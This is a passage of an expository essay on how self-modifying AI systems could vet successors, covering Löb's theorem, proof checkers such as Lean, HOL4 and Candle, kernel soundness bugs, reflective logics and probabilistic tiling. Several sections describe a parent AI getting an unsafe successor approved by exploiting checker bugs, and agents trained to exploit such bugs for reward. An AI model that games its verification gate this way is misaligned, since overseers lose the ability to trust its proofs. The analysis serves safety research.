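Fallenstein and Kumar also proposed an extensible version of HOL that would require a new checker to prove only true statements, whereas Milawa requires it to prove only what the old checker could already prove.

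We can show without any assumptions that an exact copy of the current checker meets the condition of proving nothing new. To show that it also meets the other condition, proving nothing false, we have to show that the current logic is sound, and this can't be proved in that logic without a further assumption, such as the existence of an inaccessible cardinal.

In return, the second condition allows a successor to use a stronger logic. For example, a new checker might accept "HOL is consistent" as an axiom. HOL can't prove this if it is consistent, so Milawa's condition excludes the new checker. Under the second condition, a parent that may assume an inaccessible cardinal exists can prove that the axiom is true and install the checker. Fallenstein and Kumar left a practical comparison of the two conditions for later work. The same division appears in *svenvs*, a later hobby project by emberian.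 It reports machine-checked proofs for optimizing a checker, but strengthening the checker's logic still depends on an unproved reflection assumption.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a general pattern in which a person, a language model or a search program proposes a change to a system and a gate checks the evidence for it. The paper's main example has a condition similar to Milawa's. The system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the proposed change makes a number multiply whatever follows it, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24. Lean accepts a proof that this only adds to what the interpreter could already do, and `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. A change that doubles every numerical result has no such proof, so the gate rejects it. The gate's own conditions can also change, but only if another gate one level up approves. Amin lists the theory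 of repeated reflection as an open question.

### A theory that grows under Lean's control

Amin's program *climber* (2026) uses the other condition. A language model proposes new axioms for a small theory, T₀, and a certificate, which is a Lean proof that every instance of the axioms is true. If Lean accepts the certificate, the axioms become part of the theory. Amin proved in Lean that any theory grown this way is sound and therefore consistent.

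T₀ has formulas made from basic statements, falsehood (⊥), "if … then" and the symbol prov, where prov φ stands for "T₀ proves φ". Its rules are too weak to prove Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which is true in ordinary logic. Amin shows this with three truth values, bottom, middle and top. An implication is top if its first half is no higher than its second half, and otherwise it has the value of its second half. Everything T₀ proves is top under every assignment. But if p is middle and q is bottom, Peirce's law is middle, so T₀ doesn't prove it. Lean accepts a certificate for the law, and the extended theory proves it in one line.

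Amin takes the reflection step in the same way. The new axioms are prov φ → φ for every φ, and the certificate is the Lean proof that T₀ is sound. One of these axioms, prov ⊥ → ⊥, means that T₀ is consistent, so the extended theory proves the consistency of T₀.

T₀ does not prove this. None of its rules involve prov, so prov ⊥ can have any of the three values, and if it is top, then prov ⊥ → ⊥ is bottom. This is much easier to prove than Gödel's theorem, which applies to theories that can prove statements about their own proofs. T₀ can't do that, and it doesn't prove prov φ for any φ.

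The language model has contributed little so far. A run lasts three rounds by default, and typical runs add Peirce's law or one of two other classical laws, such as "if not-φ is false, then φ". Adding any one of these to T₀ makes the other two provable. The theory then proves every formula without prov that is true in ordinary logic, so only axioms about prov could make it stronger. The reflection axioms come from the program's fixed code, not from the model.

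*climber* takes one step of reflection, in a logic without numbers or quantifiers. Its documentation outlines how to take more steps by giving the symbol prov a level number and using the soundness proof for each theory as the certificate for reflection over that theory.

Lean stays the same throughout, so its logic limits how strong the theories can become. A certificate proves that a theory is sound, from which Lean can prove that the theory is consistent. So if Lean is consistent, it cannot certify any theory as strong as its own, however many steps come before.

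## Does a second, independent checker remove the need for trust or move it?

A gate that uses Lean relies on an assumption that Lean cannot prove, so a cautious designer might require another checker to accept the proof too. If Lean accepts a proof of Safe(V), the successor V really is safe provided that:

- Lean's kernel follows the rules of its logic and has no bug that lets an invalid proof through (the implementation);
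- the logic is sound for claims like Safe(V), for which consistency is enough (the logic);
- the formal claim describes the program that will actually run, and captures what people mean by "safe" (the specification).

Löb's theorem concerns only the logic, and does not stop a theory from verifying its own checker's code.

| What may be wrong | Does another kernel for the same logic help? | Does a checker with a different logic help? |
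| --- | --- | --- |
| The implementation | Yes, unless one proof can exploit bugs in both | Yes, in the same way |
| The logic | No | Yes, if the other logic is consistent |
| The specification | No | Only if someone writes the claim afresh and notices a difference |

### Valid proofs that leave something out

According to kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers*, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in early 2026. In the talk *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, stressed that the proof covers every possible input. Someone then ran the program 105 million times on test inputs. According to the results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two bugs. One allowed a denial-of-service attack through behavior that no specification covered. The other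 was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports compiled Lean programs and that the proofs assume is correct.

A second checker would have accepted the same proofs, because they were valid. Similarly, a proof that version 2 of the operating system never overwrites the protected file doesn't show that version 2 keeps the file's contents secret.

A formal claim can also be true but empty. "If the input has negative length, V leaves the file alone" is true of every program, because no input has negative length. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) treats empty claims as a separate problem from claims that don't match the intended one. Its audit of AI theorem provers includes a score for how well the formal and informal statements agree. Such a score can catch mistakes but doesn't prove that the statements agree. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a 2026 university lecture,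 calls this agreement the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee. For a neural network, it may be unclear what the formal claim should be.

### Several kernels for one logic

A second kernel does help catch bugs in the implementation. In March 2026 de Moura reported that a researcher working with Anthropic's model Claude had found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel, and he argued for several independent kernels. Lean can export a proof for other programs to check, and Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean, pointed out in a talk that disagreements between kernels reveal bugs. Lean's Kernel Arena tests such kernels on valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by speed. A gate's designer would probably choose the same order, since wrongly rejecting a successor only causes a delay.

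Two independent kernels can accept the same false proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a Lean "proof" that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's official kernel accepted the refutation, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. But the refutation was wrong, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that the two kernels had unrelated bugs. The nanoda version was a week old, and its developers had only just fixed its bug. According to Lean's release notes, the official kernel's bug could also get a false proof past comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs.

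Lean's notes from the next month report that Nanoda accepted another false proof that the official kernel had also accepted. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have that bug, although it works in the same order as the official kernel. Nanoda did catch two false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built on a different bug. It also avoided a memory error in Lean's runtime because it doesn't use that runtime. The notes also mention bugs in older versions of GMP, an outside library for large-number arithmetic, that could make Lean accept wrong results. A second kernel that used the same library might repeat the error, so the supporting software has to be independent too.

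Two kernels would rarely both accept a false proof that came from an honest mistake. If each accepts one flawed proof in a thousand and their errors are unrelated, both accept only one in a million. This calculation does not apply to a parent that searches for proofs, because the gate lets it try again after every rejection. If V is unsafe and the logic is consistent, Safe(V) has no valid proof, so an attempt can succeed only by exploiting a bug. The parent can then get V approved if there is a proof that both kernels wrongly accept and the parent can find it. Kumar found such a proof in July.

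AI systems are already good at finding such bugs. According to Lean's notes from July 22, Patrick Hulin used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help find another kernel bug, though it did not affect comparator. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post, argues that training could encourage AI systems to exploit these bugs, because agents that must get past a proof checker with exploitable errors to earn their reward will learn to exploit them.

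Mathematicians can withdraw a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture once someone spots the error. A gate's mistake is harder to undo, because an unsafe successor may replace the gate as soon as it runs. All the kernels therefore have to check the proof before installation, and rechecking old proofs with a repaired kernel may come too late.

### What a different logic adds

If Lean's logic contained a contradiction, even bug-free kernels would all accept a proof of it, because the proof would follow the rules. For example, if the rules allowed a universe to contain itself, each kernel would correctly implement that rule. Agreement between the kernels is evidence that the programs are correct, but not that the logic is consistent. De Moura's postmortem describes the July bug as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

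A checker with a different logic could offer some protection here. Suppose the gate requires proofs of Safe(V) in both Lean and HOL4, and both checkers implement their logics correctly. A consistent logic never proves a false claim of this form, so an unsafe V can pass only if both logics are inconsistent.

As far as the logic is concerned, a gate that requires proofs in both Lean and HOL4 is exactly as reliable as one that uses HOL4 alone. Lean's logic is much stronger than HOL and can construct a model of it, so if Lean's logic is consistent, HOL is too. Assuming that at least one of the two is consistent is therefore equivalent to assuming that HOL is. The gate can also approve only those successors that HOL can prove safe. The Lean proof is still useful as a precaution against bugs in HOL4.

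Lean can prove HOL consistent, so a parent that reasons in Lean could prove that a correct HOL4 gate never accepts a false safety claim. A fixed gate's own theory could not prove this reflection step. But the parent's proof is in Lean, and this gate accepts only proofs in HOL. If the designers let the gate accept Lean proofs, the parent would have to justify Lean's logic in an even stronger theory.

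### Why two theories cannot certify each other

Could two logics avoid this climb by each proving the other consistent? They cannot, if both are consistent. Let A, B and C be theories that contain basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check. Con(A) means "A is consistent", and likewise for B and C. Suppose that A proves Con(B) and B proves Con(C). Then A also proves Con(C):

1. There is a proof of Con(C) in B. A can verify this proof by calculation, so A proves "B proves Con(C)".
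2. A proves "if C is inconsistent, then B proves that C is inconsistent". (A contradiction in C would have a finite proof, which B could verify by calculation.)
3. From lines 1 and 2, A proves "if C is inconsistent, then B proves both Con(C) and its negation". So A proves "if C is inconsistent, then B is inconsistent".
4. A proves Con(B), so A proves Con(C).

Now let C be A. If A proves Con(B) and B proves Con(A), then A proves Con(A), so A is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. By the same argument, B is inconsistent too. Larger circles have the same problem. If A proves Con(B), B proves Con(D), and D proves Con(A), then by the four steps A proves Con(D), which leaves a circle of two.

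Two proof assistants can verify each other's programs. This might expose bugs in both kernels, but it would not show whether either logic is consistent.

### How far the proof about Candle goes

Candle shows how much of a checker people can verify and what they still have to assume. It is a version of HOL Light, the proof assistant with the 400-line kernel. HOL Light itself runs on the programming language OCaml, and a small kernel is of little use if the language lets people bypass it. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) mentions two OCaml features that could allow this. One defeats the language's type system, and the other lets someone change what a theorem states after proving it.

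Candle was verified entirely in HOL4. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues proved that HOL's rules, including the rules for definitions that Harrison had left out, lead only from true statements to true ones. They then wrote the kernel's functions, proved that these follow the rules, and translated them into the programming language CakeML. For each function, the translation tool produced a proof that the CakeML version computes the same results.

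Abrahamsson and his colleagues extended this to the whole program (*A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, Abrahamsson 2022). Candle's users can enter new code while it runs, and this code can print any text, including a falsehood that looks like a theorem. The kernel therefore has a separate output channel that other code may not use. Abrahamsson and his colleagues proved that no code a user enters can make a false theorem appear on that channel. They then compiled the program to machine code with CakeML's compiler, which is itself proved correct. The final theorem is that every statement this machine code sends through the channel follows from HOL's rules. Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar published an extended account, *Candle*, in 2025.

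The kernel prints each theorem with its context, the definitions and axioms in force at the time. A gate would have to check this context, because a proof can follow every rule and still start from a new, false axiom. Kumar and colleagues' consistency theorem covers only contexts with no axioms beyond HOL Light's usual three.

The theorem assumes that the code is correctly loaded in memory and that a mathematical model of the processor matches the real one. It allows the program to stop early if it runs out of resources, in which case a gate would install no successor. The instructions in CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* also require an ordinary C compiler, and a C function handles the special channel's output.

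Trusting HOL4 is another assumption. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had verified HOL4's implementation and that someone might object to using one unverified prover to verify another. They answer that HOL4 can export its proofs for other programs to check, so people have to trust something, but it need not be HOL4. Abrahamsson built a checker for the export format, but he verified it in HOL4 too. Candle might one day check the proof of its own correctness. In 2019, *Metamath Zero* reported that its kernel could not yet handle many of the techniques in the CakeML compiler's proof, and described any prover that proves itself correct as a kind of circular proof.

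The consistency of HOL also remains an assumption. Kumar and colleagues' soundness proof, which Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle also uses, doesn't establish that HOL has a model. Building one requires a universe of sets that contains an infinite set. Kumar and colleagues can construct a universe of finite sets by encoding them as natural numbers. This is enough to repeat Harrison's consistency result for HOL without the axiom of infinity and extend it to include definitions. For full HOL, the existence of a suitable universe remains a hypothesis of the theorem.

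ZFC proves that such a universe exists. ZFC's own consistency can be proved by assuming an inaccessible cardinal, but the consistency of that stronger theory requires a still stronger one, and so on. Verification shows that Candle's machine code follows HOL's rules, but confidence in those rules still has to come from somewhere else.

### Who has to trust the logic

A defender of external checkers could say that they avoid the problem of self-trust, because the parent can install version 2 with a proof of Safe for it and without any opinion about Lean. Even if the parent were a learned system that predicted mathematicians would find a contradiction in Lean next year, the gate would work the same way.

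A critic could reply that the trust has only moved. The people who chose Lean now assume that whatever its logic proves is true. They cannot prove this in Lean, just as the 2013 agent could not prove it about its own logic.

The defender is right about the parent as long as people choose the checker, the gate covers only the period until the next handover, and acceptance is enough to install a successor. Under these conditions, no version needs a reflection principle for its own theory. The arrangement is attractive if people have better evidence for the logic than they could gather about each successor separately. Logicians have studied set theory for more than a century, but nobody has experience with a successor that the parent has just written.

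The critic's point matters most when somebody must choose a new checker, perhaps because of a serious bug or because the system needs a stronger logic. If people make the choice, they can use evidence that isn't a proof, such as how long a logic has lasted without anyone finding a contradiction. They might instead let the parent choose, provided it proves in Lean that the new checker will never accept a false safety claim. Because Lean proves HOL consistent, the parent could then switch to HOL4, given a proof that HOL4's program is correct. But if Lean's logic is consistent, the parent could not approve a repaired version of Lean with the same logic. Under that rule the parent can move only to weaker logics, as in the descending chain of theories.

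## Can an agent rely on its checker without proving it sound?

People rely on logic without proving it sound. If a parent could do the same, it might approve a successor that uses the same logic as it does. Researchers have proposed several ways to make this possible, including a different idea of trust and the use of probabilities.

### Extending the trust an agent already has

The 2013 agent acts whenever its theory T proves that an action is acceptable, although it has no proof that T's theorems are true. One proposal is that, since the agent already relies on T in this way, it may as well rely on a successor's proofs in T, which are of the same kind.

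The proposal treats soundness as a belief about how formulas correspond to the world. A chess program whose rules leave out castling can reason without a mistake and still be wrong about the game, and it can't discover the omission from its logic alone. The agent should therefore start by provisionally believing that its logic fits the world, test that belief, and revise the logic or its interpretation when a conclusion turns out false.

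A critic asked how the agent's belief that T is sound affects its decisions. If the agent adds "T is sound" to its axioms, it gets a stronger theory, T⁺, and can trust successors that use T but not those that use T⁺. If it instead adds an axiom saying that T plus that same axiom is sound, the resulting theory is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. If it adds no axiom and keeps the same decision rule, it still refuses to build the successor.

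The proposal's author replied that both agents could hold the belief but accept only proofs in T. The critic answered that the parent would then have to justify building the successor in T, which is where the 2013 agent got stuck. The author then argued that a definition of trust under which an agent cannot trust itself must be faulty. The author saw whether the successor acts on its proofs as promised as a separate problem. The critic took trust to mean handing over an important task, but later conceded that insisting on this definition had been unproductive.

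The critic accepted one version of the idea, in which a more basic system, perhaps a learned one, decides when to rely on logic, much as a person does. This gives up the aim of building the whole decision procedure out of logic, but that was never the aim for a learned parent that uses Lean.

Suppose an agent may take an action if T proves the action acceptable, or if the action builds a successor and T proves that the successor applies the same permission check before every action. The parent can prove the second condition by reading the successor's code, so it can approve an exact copy of itself without a reflection principle. James Payor takes a similar approach in his post *Working through a small tiling result*. He proposes proving that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly, and warns that the method will be brittle. On his website, he describes the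 result as a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself with future decisions.

The permission rule works badly for goals that an agent can postpone, because it brings back the procrastination paradox. An agent that waits can prove that its next version will apply the same check, so the rule permits waiting at every step. The designers can prevent this by also requiring a proof that the successor behaves well until its next handover. But then they have returned to the fixed gate and its condition Safe(V), where the trust in T comes from the people who wrote the rule.

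### Weaver's assertible statements

Weaver puts a weaker kind of trust inside the logic. He adds a predicate, written here as Assert(P), which means that there is a perfect justification for asserting P. The justification can be any conclusive argument, whether or not it is a formal proof in a particular theory. The most important axiom is called capture:

P → Assert(P)

The reasoning behind it is that anyone who has a proof of P can recognize it as a proof, and so can also justify the claim that P is assertible. Other axioms let Assert pass through "and", "or" and "for all", and let someone combine a justification of P → Q with one of P. The reverse of capture, called release, is missing:

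Assert(P) → P

Release would vouch for every justification at once, including those that use release. Weaver shows the danger with the sentence L, "L is not assertible":

1. Assume L. Then L is not assertible, but by capture it is. The assumption leads to a contradiction, so L is false.
2. With release, Assert(L) would imply L. Since L is false, L would not be assertible. But this is what L claims, so L would also be true.

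Without release, the argument stops after the first step. Weaver also has to give up the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain Assert, because "either L is assertible or it is not" would make a contradiction assertible.

Let S be the theory that has T's axioms, the axioms for Assert, and a further axiom saying that all of these axioms are assertible. Weaver proves that S can establish two things about itself:

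- Everything that S proves is assertible.
- The statement "S is consistent" is assertible.

S proves the first by induction on the length of a proof, since the axioms are assertible and each rule of inference preserves assertibility. The second uses Weaver's earlier formula, "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S proves that every instance of this formula is provable, so every instance is assertible. The general statement is then assertible too, because Assert holds of a "for all" statement whenever it holds of every instance.

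This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem. S proves only that its consistency is assertible, and without release it cannot conclude that it is consistent.

"Assertible" is much weaker than "true". The axioms for Assert would all hold if every sentence were assertible, even 0 = 1. Weaver therefore needs an argument from outside S. He proves that if T's axioms are true, S never proves a false statement of arithmetic, and never proves that such a statement is assertible. This result requires T to be sound. For example, if T is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", S proves that a proof of 0 = 1 exists, and therefore that 0 = 1 is assertible.

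An agent can act on assertible statements only if its designers allow it to. Under Weaver's rule, Assert(P) permits any action that P permits. This handles all his earlier trust cases, including the two left over when provability alone permitted an action. But the agent never learns P itself, and if T has a false axiom, the rule could permit any action. Weaver's agent therefore depends on a stronger assumption than a fixed gate, which needs only the consistency of T for claims like Safe(V).

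Approving a successor is harder. Suppose both agents may act only if S proves that the action makes Assert(G) true, where G means that the outcome is acceptable. The parent knows that the successor will act only on such a proof. Since everything S proves is assertible, the parent can conclude Assert(Assert(G)). But it needs Assert(G) to approve the successor, and only release would remove the outer Assert.

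Weaver solves this by letting the required number of layers vary. The first agent needs κ₁ layers of Assert, the second κ₂, the third κ₃ and so on, where κₙ = κₙ₊₁ + 1 for every n. The successor's κ₂ layers plus the one the parent adds make κ₁, so the parent may build the successor. All the agents reason in the same theory, and the sequence of agents is infinite.

Ordinary whole numbers cannot satisfy all the equations at once, because such numbers cannot keep decreasing forever. The equations are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified very large number. He admits that the solution is nonstandard and doubts that a standard one exists for the problem as posed. He also mentions that it would be easier to let the second agent prove theorems but not act, or to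 restrict which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

### Weakening the logic of belief

With capture, the agent doesn't need release. Another approach keeps ordinary-looking beliefs but drops one of the conditions Löb's theorem requires. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies this approach to epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief.

Let Bel(P) mean that the agent believes P. The conditions D1 to D3 then become claims about belief. The agent believes every theorem of its logic (D1), believes what follows from its beliefs (D2) and, whenever it believes P, believes that it believes P (D3). The last condition is called positive introspection. KD45, a very common logic of belief, satisfies all three and adds that the agent never believes a contradiction. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies and the logic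 breaks down:

1. ¬Bel(⊥), because the agent never believes a contradiction.
2. Bel(⊥) → ⊥, which is another way to write line 1.
3. Bel(Bel(⊥) → ⊥), from line 2 by D1.
4. Bel(⊥), from line 3 by Löb's theorem. This contradicts line 1.

The usual logics of knowledge fail for a similar reason. They have the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows everything.

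Ahrenbach drops positive introspection. He also drops negative introspection, the principle that an agent who lacks a belief believes that it lacks it, because keeping it would bring positive introspection back. He then adds a condition called Reasonable Belief, under which the agent believes P only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know P. A stronger condition, that the agent believes it knows everything it believes, would restore positive introspection. A second version of the logic uses a weaker condition, Supported Belief, under which the agent believes P only if it doesn't know that it fails to know P.

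An agent of this kind can believe P without believing that it believes P. That is plausible for a person, who may not be aware of every belief, but not for an agent whose beliefs are the statements that Lean's logic proves. D3 is a theorem for provability, so a designer cannot remove it.

Ahrenbach's treatment of knowledge has a more serious problem. Both of his logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let N be the sentence "the agent does not know N". If the agent knew N, N would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know N. This proves N, so by the rule the agent does know N, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published a result of this kind in 1963. The argument doesn't need positive introspection, so if the agent can form sentences like N, both logics are inconsistent even though the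 proof of Löb's theorem no longer works. The argument does not apply to belief alone, since beliefs may be false.

Ahrenbach's paper also doesn't show that an agent could delegate anything. A parent would still need a principle like "if my successor believes P, then P", and neither logic includes one. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with these beliefs would even cooperate with each other in a prisoner's dilemma.

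### Probabilities that describe themselves

A learned system is more likely to have degrees of confidence than a fixed list of beliefs. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way for such an agent to reason about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that truth is undefinable. The reflection principle is that, for all fractions a and b and every sentence φ,

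if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1

where Pr is the agent's probability. The agent can be certain of its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but it need not know them exactly.

This small gap prevents a contradiction. Let H be the sentence "Pr(H) is less than ½". If Pr(H) were below ½, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore of H, so Pr(H) would be 1. If Pr(H) were above ½, the agent would be certain that H is false, so Pr(H) would be 0. Pr(H) must therefore be exactly ½. Under the principle, the agent knows that Pr(H) is extremely close to ½ but not which side of ½ it is on, so the agent can remain undecided about H.

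The 2013 proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that no probability function definable in arithmetic can agree with the truth about every sentence of arithmetic. If one did, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. Any agent that computes its probabilities must therefore be wrong or unsure about some sentences of arithmetic.

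A sentence can have probability 1 without being true, so a theory may be able to support stronger claims about its own theorems in terms of probability than in terms of truth. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) suggests that a reasonable theory could consistently gain the axiom that everything it proves has probability 1. This closely resembles Weaver's result that everything S proves is assertible. A parent with this axiom could assign probability 1 to whatever an equal successor proves. As with Weaver's rule, whether the parent should act on that assignment depends on whether the theory is any good.

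Logical induction, also called Garrabrant induction, describes how an agent with limited computing time could improve its probabilities for mathematical statements. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where the traders are computer programs. Roughly, it requires that no trader can make unlimited profits if it runs in a reasonable time and can lose only a limited amount. A pattern in the prices that such a trader could exploit eventually disappears.

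An agent of this kind that reasons from PA becomes increasingly confident that PA has no short proof of a contradiction, even as the limit for "short" grows extremely fast. Assuming PA is sound, the agent's probability for the full statement "PA is consistent" settles at a value below 1. So it can rely on PA heavily without ever being certain that PA is consistent. Demski and colleagues point out that the agent's early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a weakness for decision-making.

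### A tiling result for agents that maximize expected utility

In *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it doesn't prefer to modify how that later self will decide. This definition doesn't mention proof. The agents in the paper use updateless decision theory, so they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before their latest observation.

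As an example, suppose a delivery robot could rewire itself today so that tomorrow it must take the north road. Would it ever prefer this to leaving tomorrow's choice open? One of the paper's theorems says that it would not, under five assumptions. The first, Limited Self-Modification, is that rewiring fixes the robot's response to only one other observation and cannot force it to rewire itself again. The remaining four appear in the proof:

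1. The rewiring is worth exactly as much as merely pretending to rewire, given that tomorrow's robot takes the north road anyway. (Fine-Grained Fairness. The world doesn't reward or punish rewiring as such.)
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an action today, without rewiring, and a road tomorrow.
3. The best combination is worth no more than the best action today, given that tomorrow's robot will pick the road that belongs to the best combination. (Faith in Joint Argmax.)
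4. That road is also the one that will look best to tomorrow's robot when it decides alone. (Action Coordination.)
5. Today's robot is certain that tomorrow's robot will take whichever road looks best to it. (Knowledge of Decision Procedure.) So the value in line 3 is simply the value of the best action today.

Rewiring therefore has no higher expected value than the best action that leaves the robot unchanged. If forcing the north road has an expected value of 6 and forcing the south road has an expected value of 4, the robot expects at least 6 from leaving the choice open, even without knowing which road it will take.

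No step requires the robot to prove that its later reasoning is sound, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. The result depends largely on the third assumption instead. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They think it almost violates the principle that an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting it in detail. They also call the limits on self-modification severe. The result covers changes to the response to a single observation, whereas a new successor changes the responses to a huge number of observations at once.

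The theorem also concerns stability rather than safety, since a robot with a harmful goal would have the same reason not to modify itself. A parent that wants to install a better successor would find it helpful to know when a change is an improvement, but the theorem only addresses never needing to change.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the third assumption. If the robot underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, it rates rewiring at most ε above not rewiring, because the other steps don't magnify the error. If an agent keeps learning from experience, its average error over time goes to zero, under further assumptions about how its choices are related.

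An agent can make infinitely many mistakes even if its average error rate goes to zero. Suppose it makes a serious error in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 rounds it has made 100 errors, an average of 1%, and after a million rounds it has made 1,000, an average of 0.1%. This is tolerable if the agent can recover from each error, but a gate may be unable to recover after it installs an unsafe successor. One version of the result also requires the agent to explore, and trying out an unfamiliar successor may be what a gate should prevent.

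One researcher who works on tiling has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and the probabilistic solutions look less suspicious. The researcher also considers expected value a better description of how agents behave, and would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than prove that every action is safe. Such a proof should include an argument that the properties persist and a check of what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong. Reasoning related to Löb's theorem might still help agents cooperate.

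More recent work applies probabilistic trust to people and AI. *Abram Demski*, a page from the AI safety mentoring program MATS, describes a project that uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second.

### Is 99.9% enough for a gate that runs many times?

A parent that reasons with probabilities can make good use of a fixed gate. T proves that if T is consistent, the whole line of versions is safe, but a consistent T cannot prove that the line is safe. Suppose the parent is 99.9% confident that Lean's logic is consistent. A statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so if the formal model of the machine is right and the kernel has no bugs, the parent should be at least 99.9% confident that the whole line is safe, however long it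 gets.

The parent would therefore meet a requirement of 99% confidence in the whole line, even for an exact copy of the running version, but it could not meet a requirement for proof. Confidence and mathematical strength also don't decrease from one generation to the next.

Lean's logic is either consistent or not, and the answer is the same for every update. Repeated use may reveal a contradiction, but it doesn't make one more likely to exist. An agent that is 99.9% confident the logic is consistent therefore shouldn't multiply by 99.9% for every update, which would leave a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that nothing had gone wrong after 10,000 updates.

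Other errors do accumulate. Each update might bring a new device that the mathematical model describes wrongly, or a new function that the formal safety claim fails to cover. Suppose each update has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of letting through an unsafe version this way, and the logic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being inconsistent. Suppose also, pessimistically, that an inconsistent logic counts as a failure even if nobody ever exploits it.

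| Updates | Chance of at least one independent error | Chance that the logic is inconsistent | Chance of either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.101% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 0.1% | 63.2% |

For the first few updates, doubt about the logic is a larger risk than the independent errors. The two risks are about equal after 100 updates, and the independent errors matter more after that.

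However, an inconsistent logic would be worse than a single independent error. A parent that found the contradiction could use it to get any successor approved, and all later checks in the same logic would be worthless.

A kernel bug is also a shared risk, since the same code checks every update. Lean's developers fixed so many soundness bugs in 2026 that 0.1% would be far too low an estimate of this risk. The probability that a parent exploits a bug grows as it submits more proofs, up to the probability that an exploitable bug exists.

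The calculation also depends on requiring a proof for each successor, which is why the parent's 99.9% confidence in Lean covers every generation. If each generation could instead install any successor it judged likely to be safe, the risks would add up in the way that led Yudkowsky to prefer proof to testing.

If the designers accept a total risk of 1%, the gate can handle about 905 updates with the numbers in the table. Certainty that the logic is consistent would raise this to about 1,005. Making independent errors ten times rarer would instead raise it to about 9,050.

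## What limits the AI systems that vet their own changes today?

Since 2025, researchers have named several AI systems after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. These systems evaluate changes with tests instead of proofs, so they run into other limits before Löb's theorem matters.

### From proofs to benchmark scores

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber gave the machine axioms about its own hardware, its own code and the utility it should maximize. Its proof searcher looks for a proof that some rewrite of the code would be useful, and the machine carries out the rewrite as soon as it finds such a proof. The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for another rewrite, which is why Schmidhuber called each rewrite globally optimal. A rewrite can change any part of the code and, according to the overview *2006* (2007), may even destroy the proof searcher.

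Fallenstein and Soares showed that such a machine cannot prove any rewrite strictly better than waiting. A real one would probably get stuck earlier, because it is hard to write axioms that describe a complex learning system and then to find a proof from them. For example, nobody has axioms from which to prove that retraining a language model on a different mix of text would raise its expected utility. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the axioms may use probabilities, so an uncertain world is not itself an obstacle.

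Practical systems have therefore given up the proof requirement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews self-improving systems and finds that they rely on statistical estimates or on scores on outside benchmarks.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes one of the best known of these systems, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system keeps an archive of agents so that the search can return to an older branch when a newer one stops improving. In each round, it picks some agents from the archive as parents, each parent edits itself, and the system tests the results on programming tasks. The agents cannot change the code that maintains the archive and picks the parents, so this system's selection process is also fixed.

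*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on part of SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems. The paper also lists successors that use other language models. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench problems, and a 2026 system reached 78.3% on the same 60.

These scores measure how many problems an agent solves. An agent that solved the same problems but also copied users' passwords into a log file would get the same score, unless somebody had written a test for that.

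### A budget for mistakes

A score can also rise by luck. Yudkowsky preferred proof to testing because even a small risk adds up if every change carries it. Wu and colleagues keep the risk from adding up by allowing less of it with each successive change.

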